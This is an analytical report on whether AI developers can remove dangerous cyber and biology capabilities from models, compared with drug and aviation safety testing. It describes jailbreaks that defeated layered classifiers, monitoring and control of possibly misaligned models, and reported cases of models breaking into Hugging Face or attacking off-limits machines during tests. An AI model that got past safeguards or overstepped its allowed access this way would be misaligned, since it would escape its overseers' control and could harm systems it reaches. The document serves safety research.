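In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion weights, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed data about cyberattacks and kept general programming skills. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the material had ended up in both the text from the middle stage of training and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning.

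On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the released version scored 81.0 per cent, and a similar model without these measures scored 90.5. The removal thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but a model that passes four-fifths of the test still has the capability. The released version also outperformed the company's previous model. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it didn't claim to have made the model harmless. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores. The result may also not apply to filtering in other fields, since a model that is good at repairing code has already learned much of what it needs to attack it.

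Other companies disclose less. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, says that it filtered the training data, especially for hazardous biology, reusing filters from an earlier model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing explicit content, personal data and duplicates, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* noted that several leading developers said they filtered for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they checked the result. The following year, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still found that model cards often left out the amount of data filtered. Drug regulators would not approve a product if its maker told them only that it had been purified.

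### Whether filtering is worth doing

Even a perfect filter might leave a model with dangerous abilities, because models can combine harmless things they have learned. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found an effect of this kind in image generators. It removed every image that a classifier flagged as unsafe, then trained models on the rest. The models still produced some unsafe images, and with real photographs from the web the rate was 23.1 per cent. Changing the classifier made little difference, so missed images probably don't explain the result. Later fine-tuning on safe images alone raised the rate further. Filtering had almost no effect on image quality.

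How far this applies to weapons is uncertain. An image generator that has learned what bodies and skin look like needs little more to produce a nude, whereas making a working pathogen requires many facts that are hard to guess. But models can work out more of what is missing as they get better at reasoning, and *Deep Ignorance* tested models that could reason very little.

Developers may also have commercial reasons not to delete text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when good data is scarce and computing power is plentiful, a language model can perform best if low-quality text is not filtered out at all. The paper did not study hazardous text, and removing a small, well-defined subject may do little harm to the model. Still, the finding suggests that a company with a large model and a limited supply of text has a reason not to delete 8 per cent of it.

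Anthropic seems to have become less interested in filtering since its 2025 experiment. A staff member who works on preventing misuse later explained publicly why the company had decided against filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He said that removing only information directly about weapons had relatively small effects. Removing enough to make a model truly unhelpful for making weapons would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the model much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research online. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of its hosted models, because it could update them whenever someone found a new jailbreak.

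O'Brien replied that he wanted to see the evidence. He asked how careful the filters had been, whether the company had replaced deleted documents with harmless ones on neighbouring subjects, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. In his own work, adding general biology to replace what the filter removed had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He also suggested giving most people a filtered model and giving registered biologists a version with further training in the missing subjects.

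The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A fall of 2.9 percentage points on a multiple-choice test is a relatively small effect, so Anthropic's published result fits its employee's later account. *Deep Ignorance* achieved more, but it deleted a larger share of the data than a filter aimed only at weapons would, and its models were much less capable to begin with. Testing a commercial-size model trained on carefully filtered data for both dangerous and useful biology would settle the matter, but nobody has published such an experiment. Whatever such an experiment found, Anthropic's alternative is unavailable for open-weight models.

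By autumn 2026 O'Brien had become less optimistic about open-weight models too. He worried that his paper had made filtering sound too promising and that companies would treat it as a complete solution, when an attacker can still retrain a model or put the information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* had argued that a model adds little for a person who can already find and read the relevant documents. O'Brien no longer found this convincing, because AI systems had gone from answering questions to doing long pieces of work. He pointed out that he can write code himself and still gains enormously from having AI agents run his experiments.

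The experiments used different models, subjects and attacks, so the figures below are not directly comparable.

| Method | What it removed | Measured cost | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents (*Deep Ignorance*) | Facts related to biological weapons, down to chance on the harder test | Less than 1% extra computation for the classifier; no loss outside biology | Resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning; failed when the prompt supplied the information |
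| Filtering documents (Chen and colleagues) | A third of the score above guessing on questions about weapons | No significant loss | No test of fine-tuning |
| Filtering tokens (Rathi and Radford) | Most medical knowledge | Slight loss in biology | Took about 13 times as much retraining to undo as RMU |
| Unlearning with RMU (Jin and colleagues) | Correct answers, but apparently not the underlying knowledge | No new model needed, but the method alters weights that other abilities use | Largely undone by ordinary fine-tuning |
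| Unlearning, then copying into a new model (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*) | Korean or arithmetic, in small models | Training a second model | Relearned substantially more slowly than after unlearning alone |
| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | Biology, in a small model | About 5% more computation | Resisted retraining as well as strict filtering did |
| Removable experts (Jin and colleagues) | 48 points on WMDP-Bio | Less than 3 points of general knowledge | Mostly survived ordinary fine-tuning |
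| Filtering cyberattack data (The Indian Express, on Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 9.5 points on the company's own test | General programming skills kept, according to the company | No independent test |

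## Whether a dangerous capability is an impurity or part of the product

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of small models without much damage to the rest of what the models know, but that doesn't show the knowledge was an impurity. A drug maker removes a toxic solvent because no patient needs it. Critics of removing dangerous capabilities from models have several reasons to think those capabilities are rarely like the solvent. Each reason is stronger for some capabilities than for others.

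### A product without a specification

Drug regulators and software auditors can tell what doesn't belong in a product because someone has stated what the product is for. A general-purpose language model has no such statement, and if its purpose excludes nothing, no part of it can be an impurity.

Some AI safety researchers accept this premise and conclude that a developer who releases a model without stating which uses are safe has released an unsafe product. Engineers verify a product by comparing it with requirements that it could fail to meet. A ladder rated for 150 kilograms fails if it buckles under 140, and a builder who weighs more than 150 needs a different ladder. A language model has no such rating. Testers look for known failures, but they have no list of uses that the model must handle or that customers must avoid. On this view, a clean test result doesn't show that the model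 is safe, because no result would have counted as failing.

Critics of that argument reply that a ladder holds the same weight whether or not anyone has rated it, though climbing an unrated one may be reckless. Tests can also be informative without a full specification. For example, outside testers gave fairly good evidence that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways, although nobody had written down everything it was for.

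People who want developers to remove capabilities can more usefully reply that a prohibition doesn't need a complete specification. A regulator can ban diethylene glycol from every cough syrup without describing what each syrup should do. It could likewise forbid public models from giving step-by-step help with nerve agents. This works if no acceptable use of the product needs the forbidden thing, but not for virology in general, where the regulator would first have to know who the customers were.

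Safety engineers already make a similar division. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream" for traditional safety assessment, which considers a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns what a model might do in any application, such as explaining how to make bombs or evading human control. A short list of upstream prohibitions could apply to the model, and a hospital or bank that builds on it could write a fuller specification for its own purposes.

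### Biology and software security compared

Much of the knowledge specific to biological weapons can be separated from the rest of biology, and few customers would miss it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates from Anthropic's usage data that only 0.85 per cent of queries concern pathogens at all. Wybitul suggests that experts could divide work on a dangerous pathogen into parts, such as obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running the equipment, and judge how often each part serves a harmless purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lists particular compounds and their precursors. *Deep Ignorance* gives experimental support for this separation, since its filters removed knowledge specific to biological weapons without measurable loss outside biology.

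However, the boundary gets harder to draw as models improve. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began diverting most biology and chemistry questions to an older model. It gave the example of a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The new model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Filtering specific documents out of the training data can't remove this ability, because it seems to come from general competence in biology.

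Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, uses two thresholds that roughly follow this boundary. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had crossed only the lower threshold. A filter can target help with a known weapon because that help consists largely of recipes and advice on particular problems, but the expertise needed to develop a new weapon is mostly the same expertise a good virologist has.

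The ability to find software flaws is harder to divide into useful and dangerous parts, because defenders and attackers start from the same discovery. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw that a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 sometimes skipped a check when converting a value to a whole number, which could produce an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number to pick an item from a list, V8 might not check whether the list was that long, and an attacker could read or overwrite other parts of the browser's memory. OpenAI told Google, which fixed the flaw, but someone who wanted to use it to attack Chrome users would have needed the same understanding of the code.

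The benefit to defenders is large. Jacobs writes in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that about 150 organisations received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in spring 2026 and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Removing the model's ability to find such flaws would have kept attackers from using it against those systems, but the flaws would have remained for attackers with other tools to exploit.

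Later stages of an attack are easier to separate from defensive work. Defenders sometimes write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is serious, but they can often fix the flaw without one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. That speed is most useful against people who haven't yet installed the update that fixes the flaw. Anthropic now lets anyone ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but the model's safeguards are meant to block exploitation.

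Moonshot's limited success with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that a safeguard on outputs can draw this line more easily than a filter on training data can. O'Brien, who led *Deep Ignorance*, still wants researchers to try filtering out offensive skills. He concedes that they could be hard to separate from ordinary programming, but says he had expected the same of biology.

### Tiered access to Mythos and Astra

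Anthropic dealt with the problem by selling the same model weights as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone can use Fable 5, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead when separate classifiers detect a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by collecting its answers. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a third version, with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

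The safeguards also affect people with harmless requests. Anthropic said they intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and admitted that some interventions were mistakes. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, interprets Anthropic's figures for the September versions as showing a loss of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of diverted biology questions sometimes comical but defended the policy. He thought that without it, Anthropic would not have released the model to the public, so users would have had the older one all the time instead of 5 per cent of the time.

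A guarded model also still has the dangerous capability, so an attacker who gets past the guards can use it. Within weeks of the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they returned with a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The same jailbreak would have been harmless against a model without the capability.

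OpenAI took a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Fadilpašić reported the model's release the following month in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). The widely available version helps with defensive work, while approved security researchers can get more help, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

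OpenAI measured how often each tier of its previous generation carried out advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them with the company's filters on and 2.0 per cent without those filters, which is how approved defenders use it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better on some of these tasks, completed 95.0 per cent. For these requests, almost all refusals therefore came from the model's training.

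In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to approved testers, much as thalidomide is sold to registered patients. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. But the security laboratory Irregular found it broadly comparable to Astra except on long tasks with many steps. The weights behind Astra, which OpenAI sells widely, therefore hold much of the restricted model's capability.

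### Reconstructing what the developer removed

A capable model might reconstruct knowledge that its developer filtered out of its training data. When O'Brien announced *Deep Ignorance*, one reader suggested that someone could avoid the word "bomb" and ask how to build a compact device that releases a great deal of energy in under a second. The model might work out an answer from physics and chemistry, or piece one together from the remaining mentions of bombs in textbooks, news reports and novels. The reader thought that even careful filtering wouldn't solve this, because a model would reconstruct the knowledge with the same abilities it uses for legitimate work. To prevent reconstruction, a developer would have to remove the underlying sciences or make the model worse at reasoning.

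Anthropic's result with viral shells is some evidence for this, since the model did well at a specialised task without training aimed at it. But many facts about a pathogen, such as the conditions in which it grows, are accidents of evolution that scientists learned by experiment. A model that has never read about them can't work them out by reasoning and can only guess.

Defenders of removal reply that reconstruction doesn't have to be impossible for removal to be worthwhile. An invented example shows why. Suppose that making a weapon takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that a fully informed model gives correct advice on each step 90 per cent of the time. A model that has to reconstruct the knowledge is right 70 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chances of getting everything right are

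0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent and 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3 per cent

A modest loss of accuracy at each step makes success about twelve times less likely. But the gap shrinks if the user can tell when a step has failed and try it once more:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent and 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

Removal therefore works best where mistakes are hard to notice and slow to correct. In biology, a failed culture can take weeks and not show which instruction was wrong. But a programmer can run an exploit in seconds, see that it failed and ask the model for another, so a model that has lost its knowledge of hacking can recover much of it by trial and error.

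The user's skill also matters. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes AI as supplying some of the resources that people lack for a harmful project. A state laboratory already has most of these resources, while a novice has almost none. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, however, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a series of practical tasks. If novices struggled even with fully informed models, incorrect instructions would be a further obstacle. Newer models may help them more.

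Reconstruction is a greater worry with people of intermediate expertise, who know enough to ask for the missing pieces separately. Wybitul gives the example of someone who wants to know how to modify a virus so that the immune system doesn't detect it. A model would refuse a direct request, but it may answer a series of ordinary questions, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A novice wouldn't know which questions to ask, but as models become better at planning research, they could choose the questions for the novice.

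### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to the idea of making a model safe against misuse. Their AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that harm depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email might urge its recipient to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the person requesting the email never shows the model. So a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong outside the model, in this case in the scanners that check email for dangerous links.

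They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They wrote in 2024 that information about pathogens is on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that couldn't help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

This argument counts more against refusal training than against removal. A model trained to refuse has to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, and it lacks the information to do that well. Removal avoids this problem because nobody gets the information, whatever their reasons, but this means a vaccine researcher loses as much as a terrorist. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people need the knowledge, and few need weapons-specific biology.

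A law teacher who commented on the essay thought its title went too far, because governments regulate aircraft and prescription drugs themselves to make them safe in ordinary use, even though people have used aircraft as weapons and drugs to feed addictions. This is a good objection to the title but only partly answers the argument, because aircraft certification deals with faulty equipment and leaves hijackers to other defences. The comparison therefore supports rules about how a model behaves in normal use, and also Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for outside defences against deliberate misuse. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, argued that some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

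Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so no context could make a request for them acceptable, and the same goes for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example because a model can't detect whether the person pictured consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nudity, since users would lose much less without nude images than without email.

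Developers of image models had already gone further and removed such material from the training data. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the data for DALL-E 2, and that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator, removed sexual content. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had relied on a safety filter that users could disable by deleting a few lines of code. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can target the harmful use without losing too many good ones. The ability to generate sexual images meets these conditions fairly well in an open-weight model, unlike the ability to write persuasive emails.

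Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor cited work which found that using open models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. Mythos has since helped companies find thousands of critical flaws. This makes their preferred remedy of strengthening defences outside the model more important, because owners of vulnerable software need to repair it before attackers get similar models. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience the overall approach to catastrophic risks.

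### Hostile users and a model's own aims

Unlike an impurity or a crack, a hostile user has intentions. The model may also cause harm that no user asked for, if training has given it aims that conflict with its instructions. CSIS points out that these dangers can occur separately, since an obedient model can help a criminal and a disobedient one can be too weak to do much damage.

Removing knowledge from a model works fairly well against hostile users. If the model doesn't know the recipe for a nerve agent, no prompt will retrieve it. The user then has to find the recipe elsewhere, retrain the model or rely on a reconstruction that may be wrong.

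A model with harmful aims of its own wouldn't depend on any particular subject in the same way, because it could use planning, programming and persuasion, skills that customers also pay for. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares relying on such skills to work only for safe tasks to training an AI to drive red cars and relying on it to be unable to drive blue ones. An AI that could persuade any politician of anything would need a detailed understanding of how people think and react, and it could use that understanding against its operators. Filtering out facts doesn't change a model's aims, and a model with internet access could look those facts up.

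Removal may still help a little. Many proposals for controlling untrustworthy models rely on computer security, such as isolating a model from the internet, and O'Brien argues that a model that knows less about hacking would be easier to contain. He has also begun studying how much published discussion of AI control and testing appears in training data, with the idea of filtering it out. But developers would be reluctant to give up the programming skill that overlaps with hacking, and one that wants a cybersecurity model can't. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, using the skills the test was meant to measure.

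OpenAI responded by training for restraint. It gave GPT-6 Cyber a difficult task and placed it among computers that were deliberately easy to break into but off limits. Riley reported that, without special instructions, the model attacked one of these computers in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor. When the model was given safety instructions, OpenAI recorded no violations. The 0.07 per cent rate is a large improvement, but it would still produce about 700 violations in a million similar runs.

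In more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol. But Campus Technology also reported that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. A developer that leaves dangerous capabilities in a model and relies on the model to behave safely needs that kind of monitoring to keep working.

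### Controlling who gets access

Most of these objections favor leaving the capability in the model and controlling who may use it. Wybitul's proposal is the most systematic version. He starts from the problem that a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could ask the same question about viral proteins. A model can't rely on what users say about themselves, because anyone can make up a profession, but an identity check or a biosafety certificate is harder to fake.

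Under his scheme, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what a person must prove to access each. Basic biology would be open to everyone. Protocols for editing genes might require an identity check, which he says costs less than $2 per user, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. A classifier identifies the category of the model's output and blocks or records the answer if the user lacks the right credentials. Even a crude classifier that blocked every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries, close to the 0.5 per cent that one existing safety system refused by mistake.

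The scheme can't do much about knowledge that is dangerous but indispensable to ordinary work. If every piece of a harmful project is also a routine part of harmless ones, the developer has to ask nearly everyone for credentials or let attackers assemble the pieces. Software security is closer to this situation than biology is. Classifiers also make mistakes, and they are often smaller and less capable than the model they monitor, so an attacker may be able to disguise a conversation from the classifier in a form the model can still interpret.

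Access control also affects people who have done nothing wrong. It links their names to their questions, which creates a record that someone could steal or a government could demand. Anthropic began keeping all traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' data. Researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates may be shut out, though Wybitul suggests that developers could approve them individually. His proposal is high-level, and he hasn't tested it.

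Credentials can also end up with the wrong person. OpenAI checks the identity of approved security researchers, monitors their use and requires a legal declaration. From September 2026, it also required individual users to have hardware security keys. Even so, it acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks from both misuse and misalignment. Vetting users doesn't address misalignment, because a model can go beyond its instructions even when the researcher using it is honest. These checks also don't work for open-weight models.

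### Four capabilities classified

To decide which of the three cases a capability falls under, a developer needs to know whether customers need it, whether it can be removed without removing something else, and whether the danger comes from the information the model contains or from how the model behaves.

The ability to give instructions for making a known nerve agent is an impurity, because hardly any customer needs the instructions and a filter can find them in the training data. The developer should filter them out, especially if it plans to publish the model's weights. An expert chemist might still get a capable model to reconstruct the instructions, but experts need the model's help least.

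The ability to find flaws in software is an inseparable hazard. Anyone who repairs code needs it, and removing it would leave more flaws for attackers to find by other means. A company that hosts its model can let everyone find flaws but allow only approved users to use the model to exploit them. Publishing the weights removes that control, so a company considering it has to decide whether the benefit to defenders justifies giving attackers the same abilities.

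Deceiving the people who supervise the model is a structural flaw. Recognising fraud requires knowledge of how lies work, so the developer has to keep that knowledge in the model and control how it is used through training, testing and monitoring.

**Predicting how mutations will change a virus** is the hardest of the four to classify. It would be an impurity for most customers, who would never notice its absence, but part of the product for a company developing gene therapies. Deleting documents about weapons wouldn't remove it, because the model appears to learn it from general biology. That makes it an inseparable hazard in the weights, so a developer would have to restrict it to vetted biologists or train a separate model with much less biology for everyone else.

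## What testing can prove about drugs, aircraft and AI models

A developer that leaves a dangerous capability in a model has to show that the model and its safeguards will almost always prevent that capability from being used. The obvious evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. Drug companies and aircraft makers also rely on such runs, but simple statistics limits what they can conclude from them.

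### The rule of three

Suppose that a product fails in each trial with probability p, and that one trial doesn't affect another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean run would have been a remarkable piece of luck, and statisticians treat that value of p as ruled out with 95 per cent confidence. The highest value they can't rule out is the one that satisfies

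(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. This result is called the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate, since the true rate may well be zero. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent changes the 3 to 4.6. At 95 per cent confidence, a single failure during the run changes it to about 4.7.

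If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the company can rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 of them could still have the reaction, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. Drug regulators accept a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 from a mutagenic impurity. To test for a risk that low directly, a company would have to follow 300,000 patients for life without seeing a single case, which is impossible because a third of people get cancer anyway.

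Showing that an aircraft system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing. That is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 340 years for a thousand units running day and night.

If a language model gives no harmful answers to a million random prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be 3 in a million. At an assumed billion requests a day, that would be 3,000 harmful answers daily.

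Running enough tests is easier for a model than for an aircraft. Copies of a model are identical and can run in parallel, so a company with that much traffic could in principle test 3 billion prompts by replaying three days of it, which would lower the limit to one failure a day. But someone has to judge the 3 billion answers. Developers usually give that job to another model, and if it misses the same disguised answers as the output filter, the test will show no failures even though some occurred.

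### Why engineers can't test software to one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 worked out what these limits mean for software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years to see the first failure.

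Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on records of six programs. For one of them, the trend reached the required failure rate after 23 bug fixes, but finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing improves reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

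A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a tester who wants high confidence in the repaired program has to repeat the long test run. AI developers face the same problem because they often respond to a jailbreak by training the model further. This changes weights that the model uses for many other things, so the old test results are weaker evidence about the new version.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, they would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours. Other strong evidence, such as the developer's record, could help, but less than one might expect. By similar reasoning, a method that succeeded in all ten of its previous projects has an 11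 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next, which is good but far too low for aircraft safety.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed to show that a system is very reliable. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion, and engineers would only have to test each program enough to show a failure rate of one in a million.

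Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, told them not to discuss it, and accepted 27 programs that had each passed 200 tests. They then ran each program on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed about 1 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if the failures had been independent.

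The shared mistakes came from hard parts of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Programs from both universities shared faults, including the one written by the most experienced programmer.

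Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one small program and concluded only that redundant versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, which doesn't make them useless.

A repeat of the experiment with AI coding agents supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and got 48 acceptable programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. If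 failures had been independent, the average would have fallen below one.

Testing can expose dependence like this but can't establish independence at the level aviation needs. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the system was a thousand times safer than it was.

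### How aviation manages without a proof

Aircraft makers don't rely on testing alone to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. They test components to failure rates they can measure, then argue from the design that the system would fail only if several components failed together. This is reasonable for hardware because engineers can put redundant computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies and shield them from each other. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic encourages this separation.

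Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation industry guidance that set no numerical limit on software errors because available methods did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed". DO-178C instead calls for traceable requirements and thorough tests, on the theory that careful work produces few faults. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

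*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that no recorded airliner crash has been due to a failure in software certified under the standard. This depends on what counts as a software failure, since in both 737 MAX crashes MCAS did what Boeing had specified. The evidence also came from decades of flying, so nobody had it when the first of these systems entered service.

Designers can also make a system less dependent on reliable software. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its flaps and slats. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could still land safely. Under guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, the British nuclear industry never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to add a separate safety mechanism. By the rule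 of three, 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support the figure of one in 10,000.

AI developers could copy this approach more easily than the one-in-a-billion standard. A chatbot can decline to answer, which gives it a safe state that an aircraft in flight lacks. When two safeguards disagree about a request, the developer can block it, though this will annoy some honest users. Blocking is harder when a model is in the middle of a long task, because stopping may itself cause damage.

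### Whether AI safeguards fail independently

Developers of hosted models often describe their defences as layers, with refusal training in the model, a classifier on the input and another on the output. Suppose two layers each miss one harmful request in 1,000. If their misses are independent, one harmful request in a million gets past both. If a tenth of the requests that get past the first layer also get past the second, one in 10,000 gets past both, a hundred times as many.

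The layers are likely to miss some of the same attacks, because they are often language models trained on similar text, and their developer may have tuned them on the same collection of known jailbreaks. For example, both classifiers may fail to decode a request written in an obscure code. Failures also overlap in programming. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and combined the answers by majority vote. Groups of five achieved only 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups drawn from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent. Mixing models helped more than changing the prompt or the programming language, so a developer would probably do better to buy its classifier from a competitor than to build a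 third one in-house.

Mistakes in code happen by accident, though, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can look for requests that fool every layer. In 2025 Ian McKenzie and colleagues put input and output classifiers around an open-weight model and tried existing attacks on it, using requests for help with catastrophic harm. None succeeded, so a developer who stopped there would have reported a perfect score. They then developed an attack to defeat the layers one after another, which worked 71 per cent of the time.

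### Three ways a model breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the chance of failure is the same in use as in testing. McKenzie's result shows one way this assumption can fail. If only one prompt in a trillion unlocks a model's knowledge of nerve agents, random testing will almost certainly miss it. A determined user may find it, and once that user posts it online, the failure rate for anyone who wants the information is close to 100 per cent. The statistics of random failure still apply to users who cause a failure by accident, but they are almost useless for estimating how often users will succeed when they are trying to cause one.

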